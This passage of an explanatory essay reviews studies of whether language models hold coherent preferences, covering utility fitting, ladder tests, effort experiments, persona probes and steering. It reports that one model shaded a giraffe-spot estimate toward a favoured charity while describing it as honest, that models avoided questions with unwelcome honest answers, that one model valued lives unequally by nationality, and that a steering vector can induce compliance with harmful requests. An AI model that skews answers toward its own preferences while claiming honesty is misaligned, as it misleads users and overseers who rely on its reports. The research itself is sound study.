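Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, the parrot has a mean of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The means differ by 0.6, which is one standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the recorded choices, and the means serve as the model's utilities.

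The size of a utility difference is therefore inferred from how often the model changes its choice. If it chose the kayak every time, the data would show that the kayak ranks higher but not by how much. The raffle gambler's numbers came from choices between lotteries, and the two methods can give different results.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models. They measured how often a model's preferences among three outcomes were cyclic, meaning that it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. More capable models also chose more decisively, and a fitted utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

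They also asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances. This held even when the model had to work out the odds itself. For example, its utility for a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average of its utilities for the individual candidates. So the utilities behaved somewhat like the gambler's, even though they came from inconsistent answers.

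Another test used 20 small scenarios, each starting in one of two situations and leading to a good or bad ending with stated probabilities. Larger models rated the starting situations more like a value function, which rates a situation by where it is likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones.

Finally, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance if there are many paintings, but an agent that maximised the fitted utility function would name that option every time.

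The forced choices can't establish that a model's preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but the prompt doesn't allow a model to say that it can't compare two outcomes. The graduate who couldn't rank law and music would also have had to pick one. An even split between two outcomes could mean that the model is indifferent, that it can't compare them, or that it tends to choose whichever option comes first.

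The most disturbing results concern exchange rates between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for the utility of saving N lives there:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. They note that if someone asks the model directly, its answer may be that it has no such preference.

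This figure is hard to interpret because it also depends on how strongly the model's answers respond to the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. If a were half as large and Δb stayed the same, an exchange rate of 10 to 1 would become 100 to 1. An extreme rate can therefore mean either that a model strongly favours one country or that its answers depend little on the number of lives.

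The low rate of cycles answers the simplest triviality objection, because a model could have failed that test, and small models often did worse. But if the function represents values, it should also fit the model's choices when the outcomes on the list change.

### Seven versions of one outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by making the outcomes gradually better or worse. Like the small-improvement argument about the two careers, their test relies on how improving an option should affect preferences. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B.

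They started from the 510 outcomes they counted in *Utility Engineering* and removed those with no quality that comes in degrees. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then turned each remaining outcome into a "ladder" of seven statements from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for example, would start with the deepest recession and end with the mildest. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the order, and 100 of 146 ladders passed.

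Each model compared every statement on a ladder with 30 fixed statements about other matters, 20 times per pair. For one ladder and one comparison statement, this yields a curve of seven win rates, which are the proportions of trials in which the model chose the ladder's statement. A curve is strictly monotone, in their terminology, if it never falls from one step to the next. They give examples like these:

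| Step on the ladder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass. Most of the models can answer immediately or after "reasoning", which means writing out intermediate steps.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
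|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped every model here except GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%. Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, they averaged 68% for ladders about life and species but only 38% for those about personal freedom. These averages depend heavily on the particular statements, because only four ladders were about life and species and three about personal freedom.

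The failures don't come from misunderstanding the ladders, since GPT-5.4, run without reasoning, chose the better of two statements from the same ladder 99% of the time. But when each was compared with a statement from outside the ladder, the model often chose the better one less frequently than the worse one. For example, a model may prefer a mild recession to a deep one, and a deep recession to some political scandal, but still choose the scandal over the mild recession.

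The test is strict, though, because one small dip in a curve's six steps fails it. If dips were independent, GPT-5.4's 41.3% pass rate would mean that about 86% of its steps went the right way. Chance can also produce dips. If a chooser had the seven probabilities in the passing example and made 20 independent choices at each one, its measured curve would pass less than half the time. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models' randomness to zero, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

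In another respect the test is too lenient. A curve that stays at 1 also passes, even though none of the improvements changed the model's choices. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curves were nearly flat. Flat curves may be sensible if the model gives much more weight to the subject of the comparison statement, but then its score is little evidence of how it responds to improvements.

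These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Three outcomes drawn at random are often very different, such as a kayak, a carbon tax and an asteroid strike, so even a rough ranking will order them consistently. A ladder tests whether the ranking stays reliable between outcomes that differ only slightly. Ajayi and colleagues also found that, for about 95% of ladders, a statement's position helped predict choices they had left out of the fitting. The models respond to how good an outcome is, but not reliably enough for their answers to define one precise utility function.

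### Does a preferred outcome make a model work harder?

A model gives up nothing by choosing a letter, and its choice doesn't bring about the outcome the letter stands for. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examined whether the preferences fitted to such choices would also motivate the model.

They first fitted utilities for seven models over four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting different policies. On average, these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition, after being told in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's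 own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promise. Across 8,400 pairs, and leaving out ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent that fails to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out this explanation by changing other parts of the prompt.

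| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won | Combinations with a reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred instead of less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The less preferred outcomes were often good too, and a person who would rather save a dog than a frog might still do her best work for either. An agent that loses nothing by making an effort should do its best whenever winning improves the outcome at all. But the models wrote better when appealed to for more effort, so they hadn't been doing their best. If they were maximising the fitted function and believed in the sponsor, they should already have written the better versions for the preferred outcome.

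The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and as with Romeo, we can't infer their preferences without knowing what they believed. But the promised consequences did seem to have some effect. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written without a sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that the models had probably learned to avoid in training, so the low win rate may be a trained response to harmful requests, unrelated to the utilities fitted to the models' choices.

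### When the output settles the outcome

In the competition, better writing could raise the chance of a good outcome but not guarantee it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models more direct control. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a threshold, the money goes to a good cause. Otherwise, it goes to a bad one. Another version of the prompt reverses the rule. An unbiased model should give the same estimates in both versions, but most of the models gave estimates that favoured the good cause.

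In one example, the good cause would receive the money only if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots. It then kept lowering the number of spots it assumed per giraffe, which brought the total to 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described its estimates as honest. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were more open and often wrote that they were aiming for a number that would help the good cause.

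Betley and colleagues infer the moral preference in this task from the bias it is supposed to explain. In another task, they measured preferences separately by asking models which leisure activities they preferred. In a different conversation, they asked the models to break a tie between two activities at random for a user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly. So these models' stated preferences predicted their choices even when they were supposed to set those preferences aside.

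They use "values" for preferences that reflect general principles, and explicitly don't assume that a model pursues its values in every context. This is a more modest claim than the utility account, which needs one function for everything the agent does. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so preferences may influence effort after all.

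Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers and made them carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as alphabetising or inventing metaphors. Among tasks with equally long outputs, models were more likely to choose the shorter version if the task was tedious. The difference was larger in more capable models.

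In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They strongly preferred questions designed to elicit what models write when they can write about anything, which Wang and colleagues call a preference for "leisure". In a third experiment, models chose between professional tasks from different industries and generally favoured technical work over real estate.

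Wang and colleagues found, as in *Utility Engineering*, that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. This is compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that larger models aren't more coherent, because the studies differed in what they measured and which models they compared. Wang and colleagues counted cycles among different questions and tasks, while Ajayi and colleagues looked for any dip along an ordered series of similar statements. Wang and colleagues also compared many companies' models by general capability, whereas the clearest evidence against an effect of size comes from three versions of GPT-5.4.

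The experiments also differ in how a model's output is connected to the outcome it is supposed to prefer:

| Experiment | What the model does | What its output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | picks one of two described outcomes | nothing |
| Ajayi and colleagues | picks between an outcome and a graded alternative | nothing |
| Zhou and Ackerman | writes or translates a text | the chance that a sponsor pays for an outcome |
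| Betley and colleagues, giraffe task | estimates a number | which cause receives a donation |
| Wang and colleagues | picks a task and starts on it | which task it does |

The sponsor and the donation are fictional, but the model can still respond to what the prompt says about them. Preferences affected the results when the outcome depended on a single choice or number, but hardly at all when it depended on writing a better essay. Zhou and Ackerman describe a similar division in earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

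Wang and colleagues call the preferences they measured "revealed" because the models face the consequences of their choices. For people, this is a good reason to trust a choice, since someone who picks the longer list has to spend more time on it. It is less clear that a language model loses anything by alphabetising another fifty words. The preference for leisure might also come from a tendency to continue in familiar ways, since the leisure questions ask for the kind of text that models produce most readily.

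### Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

A model's choices also depend on the probabilities it assigns to outcomes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues account for this by asking a model for both its probabilities and its decision. They then try to work out how bad each outcome would have to be for the model's decisions to be reasonable given those probabilities.

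They did this in four areas of medical diagnosis. As a simple illustration, suppose a model recommends treatment whenever it puts the probability of a disease above 10%. At exactly 10% it should be indifferent:

0.10 × cost of a missed case = 0.90 × cost of needless treatment

So the model gives a missed case nine times the weight of needless treatment. If only 5% of those patients have the disease, an observer who used the true risk would get a ratio of 19 and overestimate the weight the model gives to a missed case.

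Yamin and colleagues found that many models were fairly coherent internally, but seriously weak at describing the preferences that fitted their own decisions and at adopting preferences a user asked for. Their method also assumes that the probability a model outputs is the one that guides its decision. If it isn't, the estimates of the model's preferences will be wrong.

An agent with correct beliefs can still plan badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) addresses this with three games in which what is best for one player can be bad for the group. In one, players share a resource they can exhaust, like fishermen on the same lake. An agent that takes too many fish may not care about the lake or the other fishermen, or it may care about both but look only one round ahead.

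They therefore estimate two groups of numbers at once. The first describes how much the agent cares about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The second describes how it turns these preferences into actions, including how heavily it discounts the future, how often it plans only one step ahead, how precisely it chooses, and how prone it is to repeat itself or act at random. The result depends on which kinds of mistake the observer allows for, as in any attempt to infer rationality and reward together.

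Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 personas, each describing someone with particular priorities, such as protecting the environment. They also measured the same preferences with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics. The preferences measured by these tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but the estimates from one game helped to predict choices in the others.

This is some evidence that the models' choices in different tasks have a common source. But every game's prompt included the persona. A model told that it cares about the environment may protect a fish stock in one game and prevent a disaster in another because it is following the same instructions.

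### The model, a character or the questionnaire

The fitted utilities could be the model's own values, the values of a character it plays, or regularities in how it answers questionnaires. These possibilities lead to different predictions.

| What the utilities represent | If a prompt changes the character | If the same outcomes appear in a new kind of task | If nobody asks about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
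| The model's own values | much of the ranking survives | the ranking survives | the model still favours what it values |
| A character's values | the ranking changes to suit the new character | the ranking survives while the character stays the same | the model does what the character would do |
| Regularities of the questionnaire | the ranking may change with the wording | the ranking often changes | nothing follows |

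Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested what happens to a model's preferences when its persona changes. They first fitted utilities to the choices a model made between tasks with no persona in the prompt, so that it answered as its default assistant. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal signals, to predict these utilities. On new tasks, the probe's predictions for Google's Gemma-3-27B correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87.

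The probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal activity that Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. They added this vector to the activity at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with strong steering against it to about 99% with strong steering towards it. Random directions had no effect. *Utility Engineering* also used probes to read utilities from a model's internal activity, but didn't show that the activity influenced the model's choices.

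Gilg and colleagues also told the model to play an evil character. The character's utilities had a slightly negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15). Yet when the probe trained on the assistant was applied to the model's activity in the evil role, its scores had a positive correlation with the evil character's utilities (0.24). The probe was also tested on prewritten answers to harmful and harmless requests. It scored the harmless answers higher when the model played the assistant, and the harmful answers higher when the model played the evil character. The scores of a comparison program that used only the text did not reverse.

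So the model seems to have an internal signal for what is good by the standards of whichever character it is playing, and different characters partly share this signal. Changing the signal changes which task the model does, which is hard to explain if the utilities are only a product of the questionnaire. The utilities fitted to the assistant also no longer hold when the model plays a different character, which is evidence against the idea that they are the model's own.

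Someone who thinks the model has its own values could compare it to an actor who plays a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. The actor keeps his own preferences, such as finishing the play, in every role. Gilg and colleagues looked for a shared set of preferences underlying the model's characters and found no clear sign of one. They tried only a handful of characters and looked for a simple linear pattern, so they could have missed more complicated shared preferences.

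The vector may also represent something broader than preference, such as what is appropriate to say in the current role. It gives true statements higher scores than false ones, and steering with it can make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. But Gilg and colleagues point out that steering can also make the model choose tasks that go against its role.

The played-character interpretation fits the results on effort and donations quite well. A helpful assistant would do equally good work for a client who saves frogs and one who saves dogs. It would work less willingly for a harmful cause, and would prefer the donation to go to a good one. But a helpful assistant wouldn't value a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one, or call an estimate honest while adjusting it to suit a charity. One can explain these results by saying that the model learned a different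 character from the one its developers intended. But if observers can revise the character after every surprise, the interpretation fits any behaviour, just as an unrestricted utility function does.

The questionnaire is the best explanation so far for the exchange rates between lives, because they come from forced choices between descriptions, and rankings of the same kind did not improve the models' writing. It is a poor explanation for the choices between leisure activities, where a preference from one conversation predicted supposedly random picks in another. The evidence therefore supports different interpretations for different preferences. Although one utility function fits a model's answers about both lives and leisure activities, the preferences may have different origins.

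Even if the values belong to characters, the utility account can still apply, but we have to specify which agent the utility function describes. The trained network alone has no single ranking, since the ranking depends on the prompt. The network with a particular prompt might have one. If so, a company that runs the network with a thousand different prompts is running up to a thousand agents with different values. None of the experiments shows that any of these agents maximises its utility function across everything it does.

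A further experiment could help show whether a character's values guide what a model does or only how it answers questions. Researchers could describe a character who cares passionately about one cause and little about another, confirm this ranking with forced choices, and then run Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition. If the character's values guide what the model does, it should write better essays for the favoured cause. If those essays are no better, then even a ranking written into the prompt affects only how the model answers questions about it.
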